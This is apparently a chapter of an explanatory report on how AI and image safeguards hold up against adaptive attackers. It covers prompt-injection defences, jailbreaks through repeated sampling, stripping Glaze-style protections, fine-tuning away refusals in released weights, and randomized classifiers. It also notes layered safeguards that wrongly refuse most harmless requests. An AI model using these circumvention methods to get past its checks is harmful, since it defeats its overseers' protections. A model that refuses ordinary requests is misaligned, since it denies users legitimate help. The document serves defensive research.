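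OpenAI has trained an attacker on a much larger scale, using about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to find prompt injections by playing against a varied group of defending models, which were learning at the same time. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and succeeded in more scenarios than human testers had. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which the company called its most robust model so far, while acknowledging that robustness remains "far from solved".

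In game-theoretic terms, such a developer works out the attacker's best response before committing. The method depends on the practice attacker being at least as good as the real ones. Kurakin and colleagues tested how much the attacker's ability matters, using 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 queries in each of 100 scenarios. The table shows how often the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded:

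| Defending model | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon held up far better than the others. None of the three weaker Gemini models succeeded against it within 150 queries, so a developer with only those attackers might have thought it was secure. A safeguard that stays the same while attackers get better models will lose some of its strength, even if no one finds a flaw in it.

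Stored attacks also still succeed less often than adaptive ones. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from a large public contest work against recent Gemini models. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the one for adaptive attacks, because the attacking agents tried to trigger harmless but irrelevant actions, such as logging a heart rate during a tutoring task, and a model may be more likely to resist instructions that look harmful. The team also switched off the defences that Google normally puts around the models, so a customer's assistant could be harder to attack than these figures suggest.

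### Limiting what an injection can do

All these defences depend on a model recognizing or resisting an attack. A developer can instead assume that an attack will sometimes fool the model and use ordinary software to restrict what happens next.

A simple fixed safeguard is a filter that blocks any response containing text the model should keep secret. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three passwords in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. All five defences that relied on the model broke, the first after 39 rounds and the last after 277. The output filter had no leaks in 15,000 attacks, alone or combined with the other defences.

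The count of zero leaks is less impressive than it sounds because the filter and the program that counted leaks both looked for exact pieces of the secret text. A response that disclosed a password in altered form would have got past the filter without counting as a leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which makes tools for checking such defences.

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design called CaMeL. It turns the user's request into a fixed plan before it reads any outside material. Text from a document can fill in values in the plan but can't add steps. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks this information before each action.

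Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a colleague a summary of a report, and the report contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's password to a stranger. The plan CaMeL makes from the user's request has no step for forwarding passwords, however persuasive the instruction is. This commitment guards against a class of attacks, and the developer can publish it without helping attackers much. An attacker who knows the design has to work within the plan, for example by making the summary misleading, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent.

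Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, summarized the drawbacks that CaMeL's developers reported. An assistant using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one, and processed about 2.8 times as much text. None of the injections CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but the developers demonstrated two side channels, or indirect ways for information to leak out. Anyone who adopts the design also has to rebuild their assistant around it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it hard to guarantee where information will flow.

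A fixed plan also doesn't work for some tasks. If a user asks an assistant to check a message and put any meeting it proposes in the user's calendar, the message's text has to influence what the assistant does. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but people who see many approval requests may stop reading them.

Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their study because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. This counts in the designs' favour, but it also means that they did not look for attacks that might still work.

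Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test on a related system, Progent, which checks each action against rules about what the assistant may do. A language model writes and updates those rules, so the researchers aimed their attack at that model. Stored attacks succeeded an average of 25.8% of the time across three kinds of task with no defence, and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

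Progent held up, but this test used only one handwritten attack and a small open model. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the attack made the assistant less likely to obey it, so the low attack success rate may partly reflect a poor attack. They work for LaunchSafe, a company building its own tools on the same principle. With Progent, the share of tasks the assistant completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

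## Experiments on protections that cannot be changed after release

A developer who hosts a model can replace a failed safeguard the same day, but someone who has posted a protected photograph online can't, because other people may already have copied the photograph.

Tools that protect pictures add changes too faint for most people to notice. An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its features, and small coordinated changes to many pixels can change those numbers a lot. A protective tool searches for pixel changes that bring the numbers closer to those for another person's face or another artist's style. If a company trains a facial recognition model on pictures that someone has altered this way, the model learns to connect that person's name with features their face doesn't have. When a security camera later takes an ordinary photograph of the person, the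 model fails to match it.

The user rarely knows which model the company will train, so the tool computes its changes on stand-in models and relies on those changes to mislead other models too. Academic researchers released Fawkes, which works this way, in July 2020, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. LowKey, a similar tool with a web application, followed in January 2021. Once a company has copied a picture, the user can delete or replace the original but can't alter the company's copy.

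### A game over scraped photographs

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) formally argues that this order of moves defeats the user. The paper calls the user the "attacker" and the company that trains the model the "defender", as is customary in research on corrupted training data. This report calls the user the defender, because the user is trying to protect their privacy.

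They start with a static game, which has one round. The user alters a set of pictures, and the trainer receives them with the correct names attached. The trainer builds a model and tests it on unaltered pictures of the same person. The user wins if the model misidentifies the person and the changes were small enough to leave the pictures looking normal.

In the dynamic game, the user posts new pictures in every round and may switch to a better tool. The trainer may also change its methods and can train on everything it has collected since the first round. Suppose the trainer discovers a method in 2026 that resists every protective tool released before 2024. It can train on the pictures it collected before 2024 and ignore all later ones. Users may have much better tools by then, but these don't help, because faces change slowly enough that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably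 recognize them at 30.

Updating therefore helps this defender much less than it helps a company that replaces its classifier. Suppose researchers have a 20% chance each year of breaking any given version of a tool. A single version then has about an 11% chance of lasting ten years. If a user's pictures carry three versions, the trainer needs to break only one, so all three have to last. If each has to last ten years and their chances are independent, the probability that all three hold is about 0.1%.

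The advantage reverses when the person moves second. Someone who wears specially patterned glasses to fool the model behind a camera can design the pattern for that model, because its operator has already chosen it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that such attacks therefore favour the wearer.

### Trainers who adapt and trainers who wait

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They treated 70% of each person's pictures as posted online and kept the rest for testing. One person at a time protected all their posted pictures, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 people.

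| Situation | Share of test pictures misidentified |
|---|---|
| Unprotected user, standard model | 8% |
| Protected user, standard model | 55–77%, depending on the tool |
| Protected user, after the trainer adapts | No higher than for the average user |
| User with half old and half new protection | 6% |

The trainer who adapts needs only access to the protective tool, and Fawkes and LowKey are both public. The researchers ran pictures of half the celebrities through the tools and trained a model to recognize each person in both the altered and the original versions. The model then recognized other protected users as well. Training such a model is easier than hardening a classifier against jailbreaks, because the user can't respond to the new model by changing the pictures.

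The trainer can also learn to spot protected pictures and discard them, keeping any unprotected ones. A detector trained on 25 people's pictures found 99.8% of the protected pictures of 20 other people, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were protected. Detection could expose users to a new risk, since the police might take an interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

The trainer has an advantage in secrecy, because a tool for ordinary users has to be widely available, while the trainer can keep its model private and users never find out whether their protection worked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool might use secret randomness for each user, so that what a trainer learns from one person's pictures doesn't apply to another's. The existing tools did not do this, and designing one that did was an open problem. Such a tool also wouldn't stop a trainer who waited for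 better models.

Waiting for new face recognition models requires no knowledge of the tools. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on the model its developers had targeted. Version 1.0, from April 2021, fooled the model it targeted every time and worked against several others, but failed against MagFace, a recognition method published in March 2021. LowKey failed against a face recognition model that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI had released in January 2021.

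Those dates make the results weaker evidence about waiting than they first appear. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. Fawkes and LowKey failed on models their developers hadn't planned for, but a trainer had to wait little or not at all for those models. A separate test on pictures of everyday objects covers a longer period. Changes computed against leading models from 2015 misled other models of that time but had almost no effect on much later ones.

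The 6% figure in the table is for a user who switches tools, with half of their pictures protected by the original Fawkes and half by version 1.0. When version 1.0 protected all the pictures, it fooled the tested model every time. With the mixture, the same model made errors only 6% of the time, because it could match new photographs to the old ones, which the original Fawkes protected poorly.

In another test, a single unprotected picture online was also enough to defeat the current tools, even when all the user's other pictures were protected. Most people already have unprotected pictures online, sometimes because a friend posted them. A trainer could even use only pictures from before the first protective tool existed, and match new photographs against those.

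The experiments used tidy photo collections and only one protected user at a time, which probably made the trainer's task easier than in practice. On the other hand, they counted only the model's top match, even though the police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that users should look to legislation for protection. That seems right for people whose faces are already in a company's collection.

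### Protecting an artist's style

Protection might work better for art than for faces, because an artist's style can change more than a face can. A forger imitates a style by further training an image-generating model on a few of the artist's pictures. Glaze and Mist alter pictures so that the model treats them as being in a different style. Anti-DreamBooth disrupts a later stage of the process. It was designed to stop people from generating fake pictures of a particular person, but it also works on art.

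Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested these three tools on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected 18 pictures by each artist, trained a model on them, and had it generate pictures for ten prompts. They did this once without trying to get around the protection, and once with each of four removal methods. Three of the methods only process the pictures before training, so a forger with little expertise could use them.

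The researchers then showed people pairs of generated pictures, one from a model trained on an artist's protected art and one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five people judged each pair for quality and, in a separate study, for how well the pictures matched the artist's style. People should prefer the picture from the model trained on protected art 50% of the time if the protection makes no difference, and almost never if it works perfectly.

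With the best removal method, the median artist's score was above 40% for each of the three tools. The method worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so its success was not just due to famous art the model had already learned. When the forger could pick the best of the four methods for each picture, the imitations did at least as well on average as those from unprotected art. This comparison allows four attempts for protected art and only one for unprotected art, but a real forger can also try four methods and keep the best result.

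Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to remove it. People preferred the picture from the model trained on Glaze-protected art 30% of the time, whereas Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues trace the gap to small differences in how they trained the imitating model. Artists can't control those details, so a protection that depends on them is fragile.

The judges were online workers because most artists the team approached didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might have noticed differences that the workers missed, but ordinary viewers are also potential customers, and artists can lose work to an imitation that satisfies them. Protection varied a lot between the ten artists in the sample, but ten is too few to show which styles are safest. The tools give artists no way to check how well their own work is protected.

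Hönig and colleagues draw two conclusions, based on different evidence and arguments. The first is that the tools were weak when they were released. The experiment supports this directly, since the most successful removal methods used only techniques that already existed. More thorough testing before release might have exposed the problem. The second is that artists are bound to be at a disadvantage "since they have to act first". This depends on the argument about copied pictures, and it would hold even for a tool that had passed every test available at launch.

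### Old copies and new work

The researchers disclosed the attack to the Glaze team in advance. The team confirmed some of the attack's effects, finding that it significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. It also found that removing more of the protection removes more of the original art, particularly in faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures. Art with smooth, flat colours is more vulnerable, as are styles already well represented in the base model, such as anime. The team first tested its own reconstruction of the attack, and announced version 2.1 in response. After the researchers shared their code, the team acknowledged that it produced better pictures than the reconstruction, but still reported that version 2.1 protected art better than earlier versions.

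The main disagreement is about whether an imperfect tool is worth using. The Glaze team argues that imitation harms artists every day, so a tool can do a lot of good even if someone eventually breaks it. Virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are useful even though they don't guarantee future protection. When an attack appears, the developers can update Glaze and artists can protect their pictures again. The team adds that most artists already understand the struggle is ongoing.

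The reply fails for old copies because an artist can't update a picture on a forger's hard drive the way a computer's owner can update a virus scanner. Replacing the picture on the artist's website with a newly protected version helps only against forgers who arrive later, and even they may find the earlier version in an internet archive. Hönig and colleagues point out that version 2.1 leaves all previously protected art as exposed as before.

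For new work, the reply is much stronger. Suppose an artist with no earlier pictures online posts one a month, and a forger needs 18 usable pictures to imitate the style well. Without protection, the forger has enough after 18 months. If the artist adopts a new version of the tool every year, and someone breaks each version at the end of its year, the forger has 12 usable pictures after the first year and no more until the end of the second, when the total reaches 24. The tool has delayed the imitation by six months, even though someone broke every version. A version that lasted longer would add more delay, and if the artist changed style in the meantime, the forger might never imitate the new style well.

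An artist with hundreds of unprotected pictures already online gains much less from protection, because the forger can learn the style from those. This is probably true of most established professionals, who are also the most likely targets.

The value of an imperfect tool also depends on what the artist would do without it. If an artist has to post a portfolio to find clients, the tool adds some protection but slightly lowers picture quality. If the artist would otherwise have kept the work offline, posting it out of false confidence in the tool leaves them worse off. The Glaze team seems to be thinking of the first kind of artist, while Hönig and colleagues worry about the second. Clear warnings would help both kinds of artist, and the Glaze team says it will be open about the tool's limits.

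### Removal and protection since 2025

Nightshade, a more aggressive tool from the developers of Glaze, alters pictures so that a model trained on them connects an artist's style with unrelated concepts. According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by mid-2025.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that detects such changes and removes them. The test was adaptive because the researchers generated many protected examples with the public tools and trained their system to recognize what those tools add. LightShed correctly flagged 99.98% of Nightshade-protected pictures and raised no false alarms on unprotected ones. These figures measure detection and don't show how good an imitation a forger could make afterwards, but the researchers report that the system also removed the protection effectively.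 It works on Glaze too, and one system can recognize several kinds of protection.

The researchers hope to help developers build better tools, and LightShed's project page limits code access to research use. This may slow casual forgers, but a well-funded company could still generate its own examples and train a similar system because the protective tools remain public.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran another adaptive test in *BridgePure*, in which the forger also has a few unprotected pictures similar to the protected ones. These might be old posts, or photographs that visitors took at a gallery. The forger puts them through the public tool, compares the pictures before and after, and trains a model to reverse the change. That model can clean protected pictures it has never seen.

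Wang and colleagues tested a cleaning model, which removes protection from pictures, on Glaze and Mist and on nine protections designed to stop models from learning to label pictures. On one standard collection, a model trained on unprotected pictures was right 94% of the time, and one of the nine protections cut this to about 14%. With a limited number of leaked pictures, the cleaning model restored accuracy almost to its original level. In the facial recognition tests, one old photograph gave the trainer something to match, while here a few old pictures can help a forger remove the protection from all the rest.

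By August 2026 the problem had a name in this literature. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that protections against generative models "inherit a first-mover disadvantage" because the protector can't adjust the signal after release. Their survey collects other researchers' results rather than testing the protections itself, but it shows how rarely developers run adaptive tests. It lists 15 methods for keeping generative models from learning a person's likeness or an artist's style, and rates 11 as non-adaptive, including Glaze, Nightshade and Anti-DreamBooth. Only two of the other four had been shown to resist methods that deliberately clean the pictures.

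Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring how much extra data, computing and effort a protection requires of people who want to use the pictures. This measure would fit the Glaze team's argument better than a test of whether anyone can break the tool. A protection that adds a week of expert work might deter someone who wants a cheap book cover, but it is unlikely to deter a company that can clean millions of pictures with one system.

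In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (November 2026), Park, Kang and Ahn presented a protection designed with some of these responses in mind. They trained a model, PDM, to generate protective changes, and rewarded it for changes that still worked after light processing such as compression or shrinking. PDM takes about one second per picture, compared with nearly 28 minutes for another method that also accounts for processing.

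The researchers then trained an image generator on each person's protected photographs and measured how well it reproduced the person. The score is the share of generated pictures with a detectable face, multiplied by how closely those faces match the person's real face, so a lower score means better protection.

| Processing before the generator's training | Score without protection | Score with PDM |
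|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Compression of a kind PDM had trained for | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Compression of a kind PDM had not trained for | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Regeneration with one image model | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Regeneration with another image model | 0.39 | 0.37 |

PDM remained effective after ordinary processing, including a kind it had not been trained on. But it gave almost no protection once a large image model had redrawn the photographs. None of the cleaning methods used knowledge of PDM, so this wasn't an adaptive test. An attacker who trained a system on PDM's output, as in the LightShed study, might do better still.

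PDM also lost strength when the generator changed. Its score stayed near 0.08 on a closely related model but rose to 0.46 on SDXL, which has different components, compared with 0.66 without protection. The five other methods compared gave no protection on SDXL. Planning for the attacker's likely responses therefore helps, but the defender has to anticipate the right ones. Park and colleagues suggest adding regeneration and more types of model to the training, but they don't know whether the resulting protection would survive.

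### Safeguards in released model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights, much like an artist who posts a picture, cannot change the protections on copies that others already have. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but anyone with a copy can then fine-tune it, which means training it further by adjusting the weights in small steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people could consistently undo existing tamper-resistant safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

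Most of these safeguards suppress knowledge that remains in the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from learning it. They removed documents on potentially dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of them. The stricter version dropped about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

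The tests used multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. That was more than ten times the amount withstood by safeguards that developers add after the main training.

Filtering also survived training with no hostile purpose. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics, but it quickly disabled Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with jailbreaks. A company that adapted a model protected by Circuit Breakers to its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

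A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Circuit Breakers helped with this, so the team combined the two defences, but none of the defences resisted an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information. The further training also took fairly little compute. Its 10,000 steps ran in about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a determined group could run far more. The results show that filtering makes misuse harder, but not that it puts misuse beyond a serious attacker's reach.

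Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, tried to make the model itself harder to teach. Fine-tuning relies on gradients, which show how much a small change to each weight would improve the model's answers. If a gradient is close to zero, training barely changes that weight. The method has three steps:

- The developer briefly trains a throwaway copy of the model on examples of the forbidden material and records which internal units become more active.
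- It returns to the original model and trains it to push those units into a range where their gradients are small.
- During the same training, it suppresses forbidden answers and practises ordinary tasks, so that the model stays useful.

The researchers then fine-tuned the protected models, as an attacker would. In the first two tests below, the model already had hazardous knowledge that the developer wanted to remove, and the score is the share of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. In the other two, the developer wanted to stop a model with nine billion weights from learning private facts about certain people, and the score measures how much of that information someone could extract.

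| Test after further training | No defence | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.4% | 34.1% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 43.8% | 30.2% |
| Private facts the developer had prepared for | 90.9% | 45.1% |
| Other private facts about the same people | 90.9% | 92.9% |

The biology result looks strong, but the attack probably ended too early to separate a lasting defence from a temporary one. It lasted 150 steps, compared with 10,000 in the filtering study. Even an older method that only suppresses existing knowledge scored 34.8% in the same test, where guessing among four answers would give 25%.

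In the experiment on private facts, the defence depended heavily on guessing what the attacker would train on. Sealing halved the score when the attacker used the same facts the developer had used to prepare the defence, but made no useful difference when the attacker used other facts about the same people. Even when the facts matched, the protection was temporary, and with a different amount of training the attacker reached 96% while keeping the model useful for other tasks. Sealing did better on some smaller models, including one on which it reduced the highest such score from 50% to 28% even with facts the developer had not used.

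None of these attacks was fully adaptive. Li and colleagues define success as resisting every attack in a broad class, including those in which attackers choose their own training method, but they tested only standard fine-tuning. An attacker who had read the paper might try to bypass the sealed units, and could keep trying on a private copy without anyone noticing.

An old photograph of a face remains useful to a recognition company for decades, but someone who wants a capable model will usually move on to a newer one. A safeguard on an old model may therefore only have to last until better models are freely available, provided that those are safe too. This helps the defender little if the old model can already do a particular dangerous task, because it will still be able to do that task after newer models are released.

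A developer can also filter the training data and keep the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could then let the model draw on a separate database of the missing knowledge only in sessions with trusted users. If a trusted user turned out to be dangerous, the developer could cut off access to the database without retraining the model.

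## Experiments on randomized and quickly updated AI safeguards

Unlike the owner of a scraped photograph, a company that hosts its own model can choose a classifier at random for each request and replace a classifier after an attack gets through. Researchers tested random selection mainly on image classifiers between 2020 and 2023. The main tests of replacement use language models.

### Drawing one of two classifiers

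Suppose a company has two classifiers and wants to stop a particular dangerous request. The attacker can reword the request and knows how both classifiers work, but not which one the company will pick at random.

| What the attacker can find | Success against either classifier alone | Success against an even mix |
|---|---|---|
| One wording that defeats the first and another that defeats the second, but none that defeats both | 100% | 50% |
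| A wording that defeats both | 100% | 100% |

The first row is like the two-channel game because the attacker has to guess the defender's choice. In the second row, the attacker doesn't have to guess, so randomizing doesn't help. Choosing a classifier at random therefore helps only if an input that defeats one classifier often fails against the other.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when choosing randomly between two classifiers is more robust than using the better one alone. Let a and b be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can defeat the first and the second classifier. Let d be the share on which it can defeat each one separately, but not both with the same change. Random choice helps only if d is larger than the difference between a and b. It then works best to use each classifier half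 the time, which gives an attack success rate of (a + b − d)/2.

If a is 40%, b is 50% and d is 30%, an even mix lowers the rate to 30%. If d is only 5%, the mix gives 42.5%, so the company should use only the first classifier. An even mix also can't lower the rate below half the weaker classifier's rate, so adding a poor classifier to a good one usually raises the rate.

The company could instead run both classifiers on every request and block whatever either one flags. That would stop the attacker completely in the first row of the table. Drawing one at random makes sense only if running both is too expensive or causes too many false alarms. If each classifier wrongly blocks a different 2% of harmless requests, running both blocks 4% of them, while drawing one blocks 2%.

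### What happened with image classifiers

The theoretical case for randomizing among classifiers looked strong at first. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) modelled attacks on an image classifier as a zero-sum game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for tampering. They proved that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, and that for any single classifier there is a random mixture with a lower worst-case error.

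They also built such a mixture. They trained one classifier to resist tampered images, attacked it, and trained a second classifier on the resulting images. The mixture used the first classifier 80% of the time. On a standard set of small images, it labelled 55% correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist tampering. The attack was adaptive, accounting for both classifiers and the probability of using each.

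Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the attack had been too weak. It changed each picture in the direction that most increased the average error of the two classifiers. When the classifiers have different weaknesses, a change that compromises between them may fool neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack targeted the classifiers one at a time and kept a change only if it didn't make the mixture more accurate.

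In Dbouk and Shanbhag's reproduction of Pinot and colleagues' defence, the mixture was right 61.1% of the time under the old attack but 40.7% under the new one, which was worse than the 45.7% scored by a single classifier. Mixing also made things worse with five network designs and on four image datasets. Dbouk and Shanbhag's later condition explains that mixing in the second classifier could not help because an attacker could defeat it on every image. Pinot and colleagues proved that a better mixture exists, but their method didn't find it.

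Another of the 2022 experiments used three classifiers that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. When an attack targeted one of them, each of the others still labelled about 87% of the pictures correctly. If an attacker altered pictures to fool one classifier, a classifier drawn at random from the three would therefore be right about 58% of the time. When Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked the whole mixture, its accuracy fell to 14.9%. Many pictures must have had a change that defeated all three classifiers, which the ordinary attacks had missed because each was designed to fool only one. A developer who checks only whether existing attacks carry over from one classifier to another could therefore overestimate how much protection random selection gives.

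These tests measured the average result of one random draw per picture. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, instead let the attacker submit the same picture repeatedly. They called the advantage gained from repetition the "Nag Factor". One defence they tested adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on the label. They compared it with a version that uses the same noise every time. The random version became less accurate with each extra attempt, but the fixed version did not, because it always gave the same answer to the same picture.

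Lucas and colleagues also checked whether fixing the noise made defences easier to beat for an attacker who could inspect them. It made almost no difference for two of the three defences. The third, DiffPure, fell from 88% accuracy under attack to 67% with a single noise pattern, but reached 83% when it alternated between two patterns and matched the original with three. DiffPure therefore benefited from some variety, but most of the protection came from the way these defences clean or average the picture, which doesn't need randomness.

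Randomization works better when each attempt takes the attacker some effort. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) reports that mixtures of two decision trees, which are simple rule-based classifiers, beat the best single tree when changing features was neither very easy nor very hard for the people being classified. This advantage remained when people pooled what they had observed, whereas hiding a fixed classifier gave no lasting advantage.

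### Randomness around language models

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker can gain by asking again. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small older model, without any jailbreak. None succeeded when the model answered once, but when it answered each request 100 times, an automated judge found at least one specific and convincing answer for half of them.

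That figure may be too high, because a judge that grades 100 answers has many chances to make a mistake, and some of the answers were incoherent. A cruder judge, which checked only for refusal phrases, counted all 50 requests as successes. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) likewise found that success rises with the number of answers, and that much of the increase came in the earlier attempts.

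Some developers add randomness to their safeguards. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes software that places a user's input between two markers and tells the model where the input begins and ends. The software picks the markers at random from a fixed set for each request, so an attacker can't easily write text that appears to end the input and start a new instruction. But the set is public, and a marker leaked in one answer may be used again.

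Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, generated new markers for every request instead. On Llama 3.3 70B, this cut the success rate of an attack using altered spelling and urgent language from 88% to 38%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same attack's success rate fell from 45% to 38%, which could be due to chance.

Unpredictability may not have caused even the larger drop. The attack was a fixed text that contained no guessed or reused markers. The new markers also looked different from the old ones, and their form may have made the boundary clearer to the model. A test with one secret marker in the new form would help separate the two explanations. Fresh markers limit the damage from a leak. When an attack prompted the model to repeat its markers, the model did so every time, but those markers were useless for the next request. None of the attacks used a leaked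 marker, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

Retrying would also weaken this defence. The 38% comes from 100 runs of the same text, each with new markers. An attacker who could keep submitting the text would need fewer than three attempts on average to succeed.

A company could also choose the whole model at random. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues cut attack success from 37.5% to zero by choosing among several language models. How well this works depends on whether attackers can find prompts that work on all of them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) studied 20 open models and found that jailbreaks transfer more often between models that represent text in similar ways. Jain and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their replayed attacks worked on a different model only 12% of the time.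 However, those attackers were trying to beat only one model, and the image experiments show that such tests can be misleading.

### Do safeguards have different weaknesses?

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested whether seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, another small older model, had different weaknesses. The safeguards included a separate classifier, two detectors that read the model's internal activity, and a filter for unusual text. The researchers attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests got through.

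The same requests tended to get past different safeguards. For every pair of safeguards, the overlap was statistically indistinguishable from the overlap between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. These results don't support the common assumption that safeguards with different designs fail on different requests. They also don't prove that a single prompt could defeat both safeguards in a pair, since the attacker used a different prompt for each.

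The safeguards also varied greatly in strength. The separate classifier cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while the next best safeguard cut it only to 65%. Choosing between those two at random with equal odds would let through at least 32% of attacks, so the company should use the classifier alone. A second kind of attack, with one-thirtieth of the search budget, still succeeded against the classifier 19% of the time.

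Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all the safeguards together instead of selecting one at random. The full set wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% they had predicted from testing each safeguard separately. Random selection would avoid combining the safeguards' false refusals, but it would usually select a safeguard that barely works.

Recent evidence on randomized safeguards for language models is thin. Dorzhiev and Liu used fixed attacks, Nguyen and colleagues studied retries without a deliberate defence, and Alotaibi and Ahmed studied combinations without random draws. A convincing test would let attackers tune their prompts against the whole mixture and then retry.

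### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

Updating doesn't require a second classifier with different weaknesses, but the developer has to see an attack before it can respond. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a developer could learn from a single successful example of each kind of jailbreak. Their best method had three steps:

- A language model summarizes how the observed jailbreak works and writes 1,000 similar ones, aimed at different harmful requests.
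- The developer trains its input classifier on these and on ordinary harmless requests.
- The developer sets the blocking threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

Peng and colleagues tried this with six kinds of jailbreak and three language models. Attack success fell by an average of 99.6% on new examples of the same jailbreaks and by 93.6% on unfamiliar variants. To test unfamiliar variants, for example, they trained the classifier on requests written in a Caesar cipher or in numerical codes for letters, then tested it on requests in Morse code.

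Adding the full set of generated variants to the observed jailbreaks in training cut the average attack success rate across both kinds of test from 12% to about 1.3%. A cheaper method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, worked nearly as well on familiar attacks but much less well on unfamiliar ones. These results support the earlier theoretical point that a defender gains most from fixes that block a whole family of attacks.

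The researchers chose the unfamiliar variants themselves, so the test doesn't show what attackers would do after studying the new classifier. They also assumed that the developer could recognize a successful jailbreak after sending the answer. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same collection of conversations, which probably helped keep the increase small.

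### A guardrail that changes every few weeks

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of updates to a classifier that the security company Sangfor Technologies sells to businesses. From April to June 2026, staff looked for attacks that got past the classifier. Once they confirmed a new threat and collected at least 30 examples, an automated system generated about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system kept those that were difficult for the current classifier, along with some easier ones, and trained a new version.

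The system released a version only if it scored at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lost no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. The score, called F1, penalizes both missed threats and false alarms.

| Threat, in order of update | Original classifier | After its own update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
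| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
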